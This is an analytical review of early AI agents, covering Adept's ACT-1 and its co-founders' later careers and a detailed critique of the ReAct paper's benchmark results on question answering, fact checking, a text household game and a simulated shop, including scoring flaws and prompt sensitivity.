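Adept sold automation to companies rather than turning ACT-1 into a product for the general public. It raised another $350 million in March 2023. It also began developing models that read screenshots because, Luan said, hardly any existing models that handled both text and images were suitable.

In the Latent Space interview, Luan called ACT-1 a demo and said that many other impressive agent demos had followed: "you go play with them and you realize they work 60% of the time." This was an offhand estimate about other developers' demos, not a success rate for ACT-1. He argued that companies couldn't use anything short of "the nines of reliability", meaning rates such as 99% or 99.9%. One of Adept's customers had a workflow that ended with a real truck driving to an address, so a 60% success rate would mean that 40 of every 100 trucks went to the wrong place or didn't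 set out.

Luan added that when an agent fails, it often just stops, and a person can then take over. If that is right, an agent with a modest success rate can still save work, provided that it rarely finishes a task wrongly without anyone noticing, for example by sending a truck to the wrong address. An overall success rate doesn't separate these unnoticed errors from unfinished tasks, and Luan gave no figures for either.

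On 28 June 2024, Adept announced that Luan and several colleagues were leaving for Amazon. According to GeekWire, the other co-founders who moved were Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot. Vaswani and another co-founder, Niki Parmar, had already left to start their own company. Amazon paid for a non-exclusive licence to use Adept's technology, and about 20 employees stayed behind, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). Adept had raised more than $410 million. It said that building both general intelligence and a product for companies would have required too much attention to fundraising.

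In the same announcement, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Hires Founders From Enterprise AI Startup To Support 'AGI' Team*, Adept said that customers used its product in "mission-critical production environments" and that the product had automated workflows of up to dozens of steps. This is a stronger claim than the 2022 videos could support, but it again describes the system's best results rather than how often it succeeded.

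Luan led the Amazon laboratory that released Nova Act, a model and toolkit for browser agents, in March 2025. Its training relies on trial and error in replicas of real software. Metacast's *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (2025), a summary of an interview with Luan, presents this approach as a way to overcome agents' reliability problems. The approach also fits DeepMind's earlier results, in which an agent trained only by behaviour cloning scored zero on booking a flight, and adding reinforcement learning brought the agent level with people. Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work* promises developers "enterprise-grade reliability", a standard Luan had said the early demos did not meet.

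Luan announced in February 2026 that he was leaving Amazon. GeekWire reported that only Szot remained of the five Adept co-founders who had moved there. Luan wrote that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab", but GeekWire traced the other three who had left to only two companies. Odena and Nye had gone to Meta, and Elsen to the software company Databricks.

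## ReAct on question answering and fact checking

Yao and colleagues released ReAct in October 2022, a few weeks after Adept published its ACT-1 videos. Unlike Adept, they reported scores on four benchmarks and printed their prompts. They also published code for running ReAct on GPT-3, because outsiders couldn't use PaLM.

Two of the benchmarks test whether an agent can find facts in Wikipedia. ReAct scored slightly lower than the same model reasoning from memory on HotpotQA, a set of questions, but higher on FEVER, a set of claims to check. On HotpotQA, ReAct invented far fewer facts, but it lost about as many correct answers to faulty reasoning and failed searches as it gained.

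### Thoughts as actions

An ordinary agent chooses from a set of actions A, such as searching or clicking. ReAct enlarges this set to

Â = A ∪ L

where L contains every possible piece of text. When the model picks an action from A, a program carries it out and returns an observation. When the model writes a piece of text from L, which Yao and colleagues call a thought, nothing changes outside the model and no observation comes back. The thought â_t only becomes part of the context:

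c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t)

The model might use a thought to break a question into parts, pick out a fact from a page, do simple arithmetic or choose a better search term.

Because the set of possible thoughts is unlimited, learning from scratch which ones are useful would be difficult for an agent. ReAct therefore uses PaLM 540B, which already writes sensible text, and leaves its weights frozen. On HotpotQA and FEVER, the model writes a thought before every action. In the household game and the simulated shop, ReAct leaves the timing of thoughts to the model.

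### A question in five steps

The agent has three actions. "Search" takes the name of a Wikipedia page and returns its first five sentences, or suggests five similar titles if there is no such page. "Lookup" returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, like Ctrl+F in a browser. "Finish" submits the answer.

One HotpotQA question concerns the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. It asks for the range of elevations in the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into. The researchers wrote this trajectory by hand as an exemplar, so it shows what they wanted the model to imitate, not what it achieved:

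| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the orogeny, then the area, then the area's elevation | Search: Colorado orogeny | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| The text doesn't mention an eastern sector | Lookup: eastern sector | The sector extends into the High Plains |
| The elevation of the High Plains is still missing | Search: High Plains | The name refers to two different regions |
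| The American region is the right one | Search: High Plains (United States) | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| This answers the question | Finish: 1,800 to 7,000 ft | |

The researchers made the prompts for three competing methods by deleting parts of the same trajectories. The acting-only version leaves out the thoughts. The chain-of-thought version leaves out the actions and observations, so the model has to rely on its training for where the eastern sector lies and how high the High Plains are. Standard prompting keeps only the question and the answer.

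### A deliberately weak search tool

HotpotQA's makers paired the opening paragraphs of linked Wikipedia pages and had annotators write questions that needed both, according to *LakeQA* (2026), a paper on a newer benchmark. In FEVER, the model has to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to do either. Yao and colleagues gave the model only the question or claim, without the relevant passages.

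The prompt contained six examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, based on randomly chosen training cases. Adding more didn't improve the results. ReAct limited the agent to seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER because longer runs didn't help either. Among runs that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84% used all seven steps on HotpotQA and 1.33% used all five on FEVER.

The search tool was much weaker than the best retrieval systems of the time, because the agent usually needed a page's exact title to get anything useful. Yao and colleagues chose this design to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to force the model to work out in words what to look for. The limitation is probably less serious than it sounds on HotpotQA, because the questions come from the opening paragraphs of pages, which are what a search returns.

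### The scores

These results are for PaLM 540B, in percent. In the rows with voting, the model answers each question 21 times by chain of thought, with some randomness, and the most common answer counts. This is called self-consistency.

| Method | HotpotQA (exact match) | FEVER (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought with voting | 33.4 | 60.4 |
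| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Voting first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct first, then voting | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Best supervised systems | 67.5 | 89.5 |

ReAct did better than acting alone on both benchmarks. But on HotpotQA it scored below both methods that gave a single answer from memory, so access to Wikipedia didn't raise the score. Browsing helped WebGPT much more, adding 11 to 13 points on TriviaQA, but WebGPT used a real search engine and had learned from thousands of demonstrations.

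The 2-point gap between ReAct and chain of thought on HotpotQA may be noise. Yao and colleagues don't state how many questions the main results cover. If they used 500, as their published code does, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 points either way. When they compared PaLM with GPT-3 on a random sample of 500 questions, ReAct with PaLM scored 29.4, 2 points higher than in the main results. GPT-3 scored 30.8 on the same sample, so the method doesn't depend on PaLM. According to the code's web page, *ReAct Prompting*, each model is better at some of the four tasks.

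FEVER suits an agent that can look things up, because a true claim and a false one may differ only in a small detail. One claim describes *Reign Over Me* as an American film made in 2010. ReAct found the film's page, which gave the year as 2007, and rejected the claim. Using chain of thought, the model stated that the film was made in 2010 and accepted the claim. The acting-only version searched for the film but still accepted the claim.

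ReAct did worse when no page stated the answer directly. To check the claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program, it searched for Soyuz and then for the American program. Neither result mentioned the other subject, so it answered that there wasn't enough information, when the correct label was "refutes". The chain-of-thought version identified Soyuz as Russian but then accepted the claim because the two countries worked together on the International Space Station.

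Even the best combinations scored far below systems trained specifically for these tasks, though the gap on FEVER may be smaller than it looks. Yao and colleagues appear to have taken the supervised score of 89.5% from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which tested both the three-label version of FEVER and an easier one without the "not enough information" label. If the score comes from the easier version, it isn't comparable with ReAct's.

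### When to switch methods

One combination, "ReAct first", switches to voting if ReAct hasn't given an answer within the step limit. The other, "voting first", switches to ReAct if the most common answer gets less than half of the votes, which means 10 or fewer out of 21.

Yao and colleagues treat a split vote among 21 sampled answers as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. This works when the model's errors vary, but a widespread misconception could produce the same wrong answer all 21 times, and the agent would then not look anything up.

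The results of the "ReAct first" rule also give an estimate of how often ReAct ran out of steps. Voting replaces only missing answers, which would otherwise score zero. It raised the HotpotQA score by 7.7 points, so ReAct must have run out of steps on at least 7.7% of the questions. If voting was right on a third of those questions, as it was overall, the figure is about 23%. On FEVER, the gain was only 1.1 points, which by the same reasoning suggests about 2%.

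Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from voting among chain-of-thought samples, which scored 33.4% without ReAct. Adding ReAct to voting raised scores by at most 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 points on FEVER. The combinations also used less computation, needing only three to five samples to match voting with 21.

### Loops and useless searches

To find out how the methods failed on HotpotQA, the researchers read 200 randomly chosen trajectories. For both ReAct and chain of thought, they took 50 that exact match counted as correct and 50 that it counted as wrong. The last two columns of this table combine their percentages with the overall scores to estimate what happened in every 100 questions:

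| Outcome | ReAct, share of group | Chain of thought, share of group | ReAct, per 100 questions | Chain of thought, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with sound reasoning | 94% | 86% | 26 | 25 |
| Success with invented facts or reasoning | 6% | 14% | 2 | 4 |
| Failure: reasoning error | 47% | 16% | 34 | 11 |
| Failure: useless search result | 23% | – | 17 | – |
| Failure: invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% | 0 | 40 |
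| Failure: right answer, different wording from label | 29% | 28% | 21 | 20 |

In one type of reasoning error specific to ReAct, the model repeats its earlier thoughts and actions and can't get out of the loop. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token, so no random variation breaks the pattern. They suggested beam search, which compares several possible continuations, but did not test it.

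Another failure began with a poor plan. The question named nine members of the cast of *Hairspray* and asked for the middle name of an actress who had appeared with them. ReAct looked up the first person on the list and then the second, instead of searching for the show. It was limited to seven steps, so it couldn't have looked up all nine people.

ReAct searched for "goddess frigg" and found no page because the article is called "Frigg". The search tool suggested the right title, but Yao and colleagues write that the model had a hard time recovering after an uninformative search.

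### Did ReAct "overcome" hallucination and error propagation?

According to the paper's abstract, ReAct "overcomes prevalent issues of hallucination and error propagation" in chain-of-thought reasoning. Hallucination here means inventing facts or reasoning, and error propagation means that an early mistake causes errors in later steps.

The evidence that ReAct hallucinates less than chain-of-thought prompting is fairly strong. Hallucination caused more than half of the chain-of-thought failures in the sample and none of ReAct's. But telling hallucinations from reasoning errors takes judgement, and the researchers could see from the format which method had produced each trajectory.

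ReAct still invented some facts. For one question, it had to say which of two board games, San Marco and About Time, came out first. Its search for San Marco returned a district of Venice, and its search for About Time found nothing. It then wrote that About Time was a 2013 film and concluded that San Marco came first. This counted as a success under exact match. The sample contained about 3 successes that relied on invented facts for ReAct and 7 for chain of thought, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

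The abstract's claim about error propagation doesn't fit the results. A model that loops after a wrong step, or can't recover from a failed search, is propagating an error. By the estimate above, ReAct got about 51 questions in 100 wrong because of reasoning errors and useless searches, and chain of thought got the same number wrong because of reasoning errors and hallucinations. These figures come from small samples, but they suggest that ReAct mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. Yao and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between factuality and flexibility, which is more accurate than their abstract.

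The tradeoff may still be worthwhile, because a user can see that an agent has failed when it runs out of steps, but an invented fact looks like any other answer. A reader can also check ReAct's trajectory to see which facts came from Wikipedia.

### Smaller models and fine-tuning

With the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct prompting gave the worst HotpotQA results of the four basic methods. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples.

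Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned the smaller models on 3,000 trajectories. To avoid the cost of having people write them, they had the largest PaLM model answer questions using ReAct and kept the attempts that reached the correct answer. They prepared training data for the other three methods in the same way. This resembles behaviour cloning, with a larger model in place of a human demonstrator. Because they selected attempts only by their answers, some bad reasoning got through. If 6% of the successes relied on invented material, as in the hand-labelled sample, about 180 of the 3,000 ReAct trajectories did too.

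After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best of the four methods on both the 8-billion-parameter and 62-billion-parameter models. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model with ReAct did better than all four prompting methods on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model with ReAct did better than all four on the 540-billion-parameter model. A developer could therefore run a much smaller agent, but only after using the large model to produce the training data.

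Fine-tuning helped standard prompting and chain of thought much less, and their results soon got worse with further training. ReAct and acting alone generally improved with longer training and more data. Yao and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning without a search tool teaches a model to memorise facts, some possibly invented, while fine-tuning on searches teaches it how to find facts. The second skill is more useful for questions it hasn't seen.

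### What exact match hides

Exact-match scoring lowers both methods' scores considerably by marking correct answers wrong when their wording differs from the reference. For example, when a question asked for the name of a television series, the model answered "Psych", but the reference was "Psych is an American detective comedy-drama". If the sample is representative, each method answered about 49% of the questions correctly, compared with exact-match scores of 27% and 29%.

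Some reference answers were also out of date. One question asked about the size of a hotel that had expanded since the dataset was created. ReAct found the current figure on the web, but this counts as an error under exact-match scoring. The other three methods gave wrong answers. Outdated references mainly lower the score of an agent that reads current pages, whereas differences in wording affected ReAct and chain of thought about equally.

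Later work confirms that HotpotQA's reference answers are unreliable. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples of HotpotQA and two other reading tests and found problems with up to 30% of the examples. Many questions had more valid answers than the dataset listed. For example, the reference answer to one HotpotQA question is "Salma Hayek Pinault", so exact-match scoring rejects "Salma Hayek".

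A common remedy is to give partial credit with a score called F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "Salma Hayek", precision is 1 and recall is 2/3, so F1 is 0.8. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, gives an answer its F1 score if that score is at least 0.3, and zero otherwise. But a correct answer can still get a low F1 score, as with "Psych", which scores only about 0.33 because its reference answer is long.

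*CRITIC* (2023) tested a method in which a model uses tools to check and correct its own answers. The paper counted answers with an F1 above 0.6 as correct and included a manual review of 100 HotpotQA cases. Ambiguous, incorrect or outdated reference answers accounted for 29% of the errors with chain of thought and 49% with CRITIC. As a method makes fewer real mistakes, faulty reference answers account for a larger share of its measured errors, so the score becomes less useful for tracking progress.

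### Search agents in 2026

Researchers still use HotpotQA to train search agents, but the search tools are much better now. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (TRACE, 2026) describes its agent as following a "ReAct-style" loop. The agent can send up to four queries at once and gets the three best passages for each, without needing to know a page's title. It has at most five turns, including the answer, and trains on 90,447 HotpotQA questions instead of learning from six exemplars.

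*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 38.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model across HotpotQA and three other sets of multi-step questions, and 26.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version. ReAct scored 27.4% using PaLM, which had 180 times as many parameters as the larger of these models, but that score was on HotpotQA alone, so it isn't directly comparable with the averages. Both of the 2026 models are very small agents trained for the task, so their results don't show what the largest models of that year can achieve.

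Training doesn't always teach an agent to search. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) found that one trained agent had stopped searching entirely and another averaged half a search per question. The paper's own agent made about three searches per question and found more of the relevant documents. Good search results don't guarantee a correct answer. In *PRISM* (2025), the system had retrieved all the evidence it needed for about 37% of the HotpotQA answers that didn't match the reference.

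## ReAct in a text household and a simulated shop

ReAct's thoughts helped more when the agent had to carry out a task than when it looked up facts. In ALFWorld, the text household, the agent completed 71% of 134 games with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. In WebShop, the simulated shop, it bought a fully suitable product for 40.0% of 500 requests with ReAct and 30.1% without thoughts.

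The paper's abstract also claims that ReAct beat agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points in the household and 10 in the shop. The shop result is well supported, but the household result depends heavily on which ReAct prompt is compared with which trained agent.

### Cleaning a knife

An ALFWorld game begins with a list of the furniture in a room and a goal. The agent types commands such as "go to fridge 1", and the game replies with a line of text. In one game, the goal was to put a clean knife on a countertop. ReAct solved it with 5 thoughts and 16 actions:

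| Thought | Actions that followed |
|---|---|
| Find a knife, clean it in the sink, then put it on a countertop | None |
| A knife could be in a cabinet, in a drawer or on a countertop, so check them one by one | Went to six cabinets, three drawers and two countertops, and saw a knife on the last |
| Found a knife; take it next | Took the knife |
| Have the knife; go to the sink and clean it | Went to the sink and cleaned the knife |
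| The knife is clean; put it on a countertop | Went to a countertop and put the knife there |

A household game can take more than 50 steps, so the model doesn't write a thought before every action as it did on HotpotQA. The examples that Yao and colleagues wrote contain thoughts mainly where the agent has to plan, notice that it has finished a step or guess where an object might be. In the knife game, the agent took 11 actions in a row without writing a thought.

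The agent searched less carefully than it had planned. Three of the cabinets and all three drawers were closed, and the agent didn't open any of them, so it would have missed a knife inside.

The acting-only version played the same game and found the knife after two moves. It then tried to clean the knife at a countertop instead of going to the sink. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the agent kept repeating the same commands. Yao and colleagues argue that a thought would have recorded that the agent had the knife and needed to go to the sink next. They chose this example to illustrate their point, but ReAct also scored higher overall.

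### Scores by type of task

The trained agent in the comparison is BUTLER, which *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced along with the household games. BUTLER learned by imitation, practising in training games while a rule-based expert supplied the correct actions. The test games take place in rooms it had not seen.

| Task | Games | ReAct, average of six prompts | ReAct, best of six | Acting only, best of six | BUTLER |
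|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 24 | 65% | 92% | 88% | 46% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 18 | 55% | 78% | 72% | 22% |
| Clean an object and put it somewhere | 31 | 39% | 58% | 42% | 39% |
| Heat an object and put it somewhere | 23 | 83% | 96% | 74% | 74% |
| Cool an object and put it somewhere | 21 | 76% | 86% | 67% | 100% |
| Put two objects somewhere | 17 | 24% | 41% | 41% | 24% |
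| All | 134 | 57% | 71% | 45% | 37% |

ReAct's weakest task was placing two objects. Its best prompt succeeded in 7 of 17 games, no more than the best acting-only prompt. ReAct also had difficulty with cleaning, although cleaning follows the same pattern as heating, where it did very well. Yao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

BUTLER also tended to repeat commands that had failed. Shridhar and colleagues used beam search to produce an alternative command after a failure, which raised BUTLER's success rate from 22% to 37%. This result gives some support to Yao and colleagues' suggestion that beam search might fix ReAct's loops on HotpotQA.

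### Six prompts and the best of them

For each type of task, Yao and colleagues wrote three trajectories and put two in each prompt. They made six prompts, one for each ordered pair. The success rate over all 134 games ranged from 48% with the worst set of prompts to 71% with the best, and averaged 57%.

The researchers identified the best set by its score on the evaluation games themselves. A developer who had to choose a set beforehand, with no other games to try it on, should expect a score of about 57%.

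Picking the highest of several scores would produce a flattering number even if all the prompts were equally good. With a true success rate of 57%, the standard error on 134 games is

√(0.57 × 0.43 / 134) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 points. The highest of six independent scores lies on average about 1.27 standard errors above the mean, so luck alone would lift the best one to about 62%. The actual best was 71%, which suggests that some prompts really were better than others. But some of its lead is probably luck, and only a fresh set of games could show how much.

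The 34-point lead over BUTLER is the difference between ReAct's best score, 71%, and BUTLER's 37%. With ReAct's average score, the lead is 20 points. BUTLER's score also comes from the best of eight runs, but Shridhar and colleagues picked that run by its score on the training games, so the choice didn't inflate the test result in the same way.

A second problem with the comparison is that the 37% comes from a single BUTLER agent trained on all six types of task, while ReAct received a different prompt for each type. Shridhar and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each type, and BUTLER's scores in the individual rows of the table come from those agents. Weighted by the number of games of each type, those scores average about 52%. In another experiment, they selected the separate agents by their results on the evaluation games, as Yao and colleagues did with their prompts, and the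 weighted average was about 68%.

| BUTLER set-up | BUTLER's success rate | Lead of ReAct's average (57%) | Lead of ReAct's best (71%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for all tasks | 37% | 20 points | 34 points |
| Six agents, selected on training games | About 52% | About 5 points | About 19 points |
| Six agents, selected on evaluation games | About 68% | None; 11 points behind | About 3 points |

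The 34 points are therefore close to the most favourable figure possible. Comparing ReAct's average with the six agents selected on training games is fairer, because both sides specialise by task and neither benefits from selection on the test.

The evidence that thoughts help is stronger. Each ReAct prompt had an acting-only counterpart made from the same trajectories, and ReAct won all six of these comparisons. Its success rate was between 33% and 90% higher in relative terms, and 62% higher on average. Even the worst ReAct set beat the best acting-only set, 48% to 45%. (The acting-only prompt that the paper prints for the cleaning task still contains one thought, apparently by mistake.)

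The size of the benefit is less certain. Each task type has its own prompts, so a developer could pick the best one for each type instead of using one set throughout. Based on the scores in the table, this would raise ReAct from 71% to about 75% and acting alone from 45% to about 63%, shrinking the gap from 26 points to about 12. This relies even more on choosing prompts by their scores on the test games, but some acting-only prompts did work well for particular tasks.

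### What "one or two examples" meant

According to the abstract, ReAct beat the trained agents with "only one or two in-context examples". Each prompt did contain that few, but the household test used 18 trajectories in total, three for each of six task types, and a single run through all the games used 12 of them. Someone also had to tell the system the type of each task so that it received the right prompt. This was still very little human work compared with BUTLER's training, which took 100,000 practice episodes.

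Yao and colleagues repeated the household test with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. It completed 78.4% of the games, compared with 70.9% for PaLM. They used the prompts that had produced the best of PaLM's six scores, rather than selecting the best of six for GPT-3 as well. The difference is only 10 games and could be chance, but GPT-3's result shows that ReAct's performance in the household didn't depend on PaLM.

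A much smaller model had already done better. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, Micheli and Fleuret (2021) fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2, less than a thousandth of PaLM's size, on 3,553 demonstrations from the training games. The fine-tuned model completed 95% of the same 134 test games, 24 percentage points more than ReAct's best result.

Yao and colleagues mention this model in a footnote but leave it out of their table because it was "trained on all task types". That is a weak reason, since BUTLER's 37% also comes from an agent trained on all task types. Training on all the tasks at once apparently hurt BUTLER, which did better with separate agents. A later paper, *Plan, Eliminate, and Track* (2023), includes the GPT-2 model among its baselines.

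Micheli and Fleuret also trained the model on only 42 demonstrations, after which it completed 40% of the games. Repeatedly letting it practise and fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts raised this to 60%. ReAct averaged a similar 57% by prompting with 18 trajectories, which needed no training but relied on access to a far larger model.

The fine-tuned model's success fell from 95% to 57% when people phrased goals in their own words instead of the game's usual fixed format, such as "put a hot apple in fridge". Yao and colleagues don't report testing ReAct on freely worded goals, so it isn't clear which approach would handle them better.

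Later papers such as *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) use the more cautious figure for ReAct, a 57% success rate. That paper also tested GPT-4o in a ReAct-style loop with a general instruction prompt and a limit of 30 actions. GPT-4o completed 65.7% of the unseen games, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini completed 29.9%. GPT-4o, though newer, scored below GPT-3's 78.4%, but the prompts differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

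### Repeating the goal at every step

To find out whether the content of the thoughts mattered, Yao and colleagues rewrote their exemplars in the style of Inner Monologue, the follow-up to SayCan. In this version, the model wrote a thought before almost every action, but the thoughts were limited to breaking down the goal and stating the current subgoal. They left out reasoning about whether a step was complete, what to do next and where an object might be.

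The best prompt of this kind completed 53% of the games, compared with 71% for ReAct. On average, the gap was smaller, with 48% completed compared with 57% for ReAct. In the knife game, the restricted version wrote that it needed "a clean knife", picked up a dirty one and put it on the countertop without washing it. It then repeatedly tried to put down a knife it no longer held.

Cleaning was the only type of task where the restricted version did better than ReAct, by 59% to 39% on average, so the printed example is untypical. The experiment changes both how often the model writes thoughts and what they contain, so we can't tell which matters more. It also tests a style of prompt in a text game, so the results don't establish how ReAct would compare with Inner Monologue on a robot.

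A person can also correct the agent by editing its thoughts. In one game that ReAct had failed, someone deleted a made-up sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task. These edits took less effort than typing dozens of commands, but the person had to notice what had gone wrong. Yao and colleagues left a systematic study of such corrections to future work.

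### Buying banana chips

WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced it a few months before ReAct, which has the same first author, Shunyu Yao. The agent searches, opens product pages, picks options such as size or colour, and clicks "Buy Now".

One request was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than $50. The acting-only agent opened the first search result, a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps for $85, and bought it, scoring 0.125 out of 1. ReAct first compared three results in a written thought and rejected the strawberry one. It then opened a page for banana crisps, selected the apple cinnamon flavor and the pack of 16, and bought them for a full score.

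Just before selecting the pack of 16, however, ReAct had written that the pack of 6 "seems good to buy". It bought the right pack despite this mistaken thought, so the agent's thoughts don't always predict its actions. The customer may well not have received any banana chips, since the page lists banana as a separate flavour. The automatic score doesn't account for this.

### How a score of 66.6 goes with 40% success

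The reward for a purchase is

r = r_type × (matching attributes + matching options + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

where r_type lowers the reward if the agent has bought the wrong kind of product. One request asks for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. It contains two hidden attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. If an agent finds the right shoe but forgets to select the colour, it gets three of the four parts and earns 0.75, short of the 1 that a success requires.

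The average score is the average reward multiplied by 100. ReAct's successful purchases contribute 40.0 points to its score of 66.6. The other 60% of attempts contribute the remaining 26.6 points, so each earned on average 26.6 / 60 ≈ 0.44. The last column of this table applies the same calculation to the other buyers:

| Buyer | Average score | Success rate | Average reward when unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
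| Simple rule: search for the full request, buy the first result | 45.6 | 9.6% | 0.40 |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1% | 0.43 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 0.47 |
| Acting only | 62.3 | 30.1% | 0.46 |
| ReAct | 66.6 | 40.0% | 0.44 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | 0.56 |

ReAct had a higher average score than the acting-only agent entirely because it got more purchases completely right. Its unsuccessful attempts were no better. Reinforcement learning raised the trained agent's average score by 2.5 points, but its success rate fell slightly. This can happen when training gives credit for partly correct purchases.

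ReAct's 10-point lead over acting alone is unlikely to be due to chance, since the test covered 500 requests. Its lead over the trained agents is also impressive, because its prompt contained only one example purchase, while imitation learning used 1,012 human demonstrations.

### What the human shoppers did

The "experts" were the best 7 of 13 crowd workers whom Yao, Chen and colleagues recruited and trained. The average worker succeeded 50% of the time, so ReAct was 10 points behind the average worker and almost 20 behind the experts.

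Experts visited 11.3 pages per purchase on average, and as many as 114, while the agent trained with reinforcement learning visited fewer than five. In one example, an expert was looking for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. The first search used those words, but the product pages mostly use symbols for measurements, so the expert went back and searched for "66 x 66 blackout shades". The trained agent searched once, opened one product and bought it without choosing a size. In another case, an expert looked at several pillow covers before returning to the first one.

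Yao and colleagues report that prompted agents had the same weakness, checking far fewer products and running far fewer new searches than the experts. The example in ReAct's prompt, a deodorant purchase, may have contributed, because the first result is suitable and the buyer never has to go back or search again.

Better searches alone wouldn't close the gap, though. Yao, Chen and colleagues tested an artificial shopper that could see the hidden scoring information and try every product and option in the search results. It succeeded 85.4% of the time when it searched with only the original request, and 87.8% with the experts' final searches. A suitable product was usually among the results, so the hard part was recognising it and selecting the right options. ReAct's thoughts often deal with these choices, which may be why they helped more here than on HotpotQA, where a failed search could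 leave the model with no useful information to reason from.

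## How far results depended on the examples in the prompt

With ReAct, the model had to learn everything specific to a task from the examples in its prompt. In the household games, success ranged from 48% to 71% depending on which two of three examples the prompt contained and in what order. In 2024, three researchers at Arizona State University made larger changes to these prompts. When both examples came from a different type of task, success fell below 7% on every model they tried. They concluded that ReAct works because its examples closely resemble the task, not because the model reasons.

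The drop is large, but part of it probably occurred because, for most types of task, the altered prompts no longer showed a command that the agent needed.

### Four reviews in 24 orders

Researchers had known since 2021 that small changes to a few-shot prompt can change the results a lot. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled reviews and asked it to judge new ones as positive or negative. Accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending only on the order of the four reviews, a range that Wei and colleagues later cited. The choice of reviews and the layout of the prompt also affected accuracy. Adding more examples didn't reliably help, and results still varied a lot with 16.

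Results depended on the examples partly because the model copied answers from them. In another test, the model saw four completed factual statements and had to complete a fifth. It repeated one of the four answers 50.2% of the time, although a repeat would have been correct only 24.7% of the time, so at least a quarter of its answers were wrong copies. It favoured the answers nearest the end of the prompt, which helps explain why the order of the examples mattered.

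Zhao and colleagues measured this bias by replacing the new review with "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Their correction divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". A review that the model rates 60% positive gets 0.60 / 0.618 ≈ 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 ≈ 1.05 for negative, so its label changes to negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

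In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy could depend heavily on the order of the examples in the prompt. They tried all 24 orders of four example reviews on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy, and others about 50%, no better than guessing. An order that worked well for one model could be useless for another. One order scored 88.7% on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% on a version about half that size.

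On easy tasks, accuracy varied less for larger models. On the reviews, its standard deviation was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 for the 175-billion-parameter one. But the larger model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points when it had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. ReAct used very large models, so the choice of examples probably affected its results less than the largest swings suggest, though it could still have mattered.

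Lu and colleagues also point out that using extra labelled data to pick the best order of examples is no longer truly few-shot. The same objection applies to ReAct's 71%, which came from the prompt set that did best on the test games.

### What "robust" meant for ReAct

Yao and colleagues write that ReAct's performance is "robust to prompt selections". They picked the training tasks for their examples at random and say they did not specially tune the format or the thoughts. On the household tasks, ReAct beat acting without written thoughts with all six sets of prompts.

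This is good evidence that, on PaLM, thoughts helped regardless of which trajectories the prompt contained, but the success rate itself varied by 23 points. The evidence is limited because all six sets had the same writers and format, and their examples always matched the type of game.

### Altering the household prompts

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested much larger changes in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They kept ReAct's code and altered only the examples in the prompt. They later published a journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), with more models and a baseline without thoughts.

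Most of the samples in this table come from an exemplar in which the agent looks for an apple and puts it on a side table:

| Alteration | Sample from the altered exemplar |
|---|---|
| Thoughts gathered at the start | "Once I find an apple, next I need to take it" |
| Gathered, with names removed | "Once I find the object, next I need to take it" |
| Placebo thoughts | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" |
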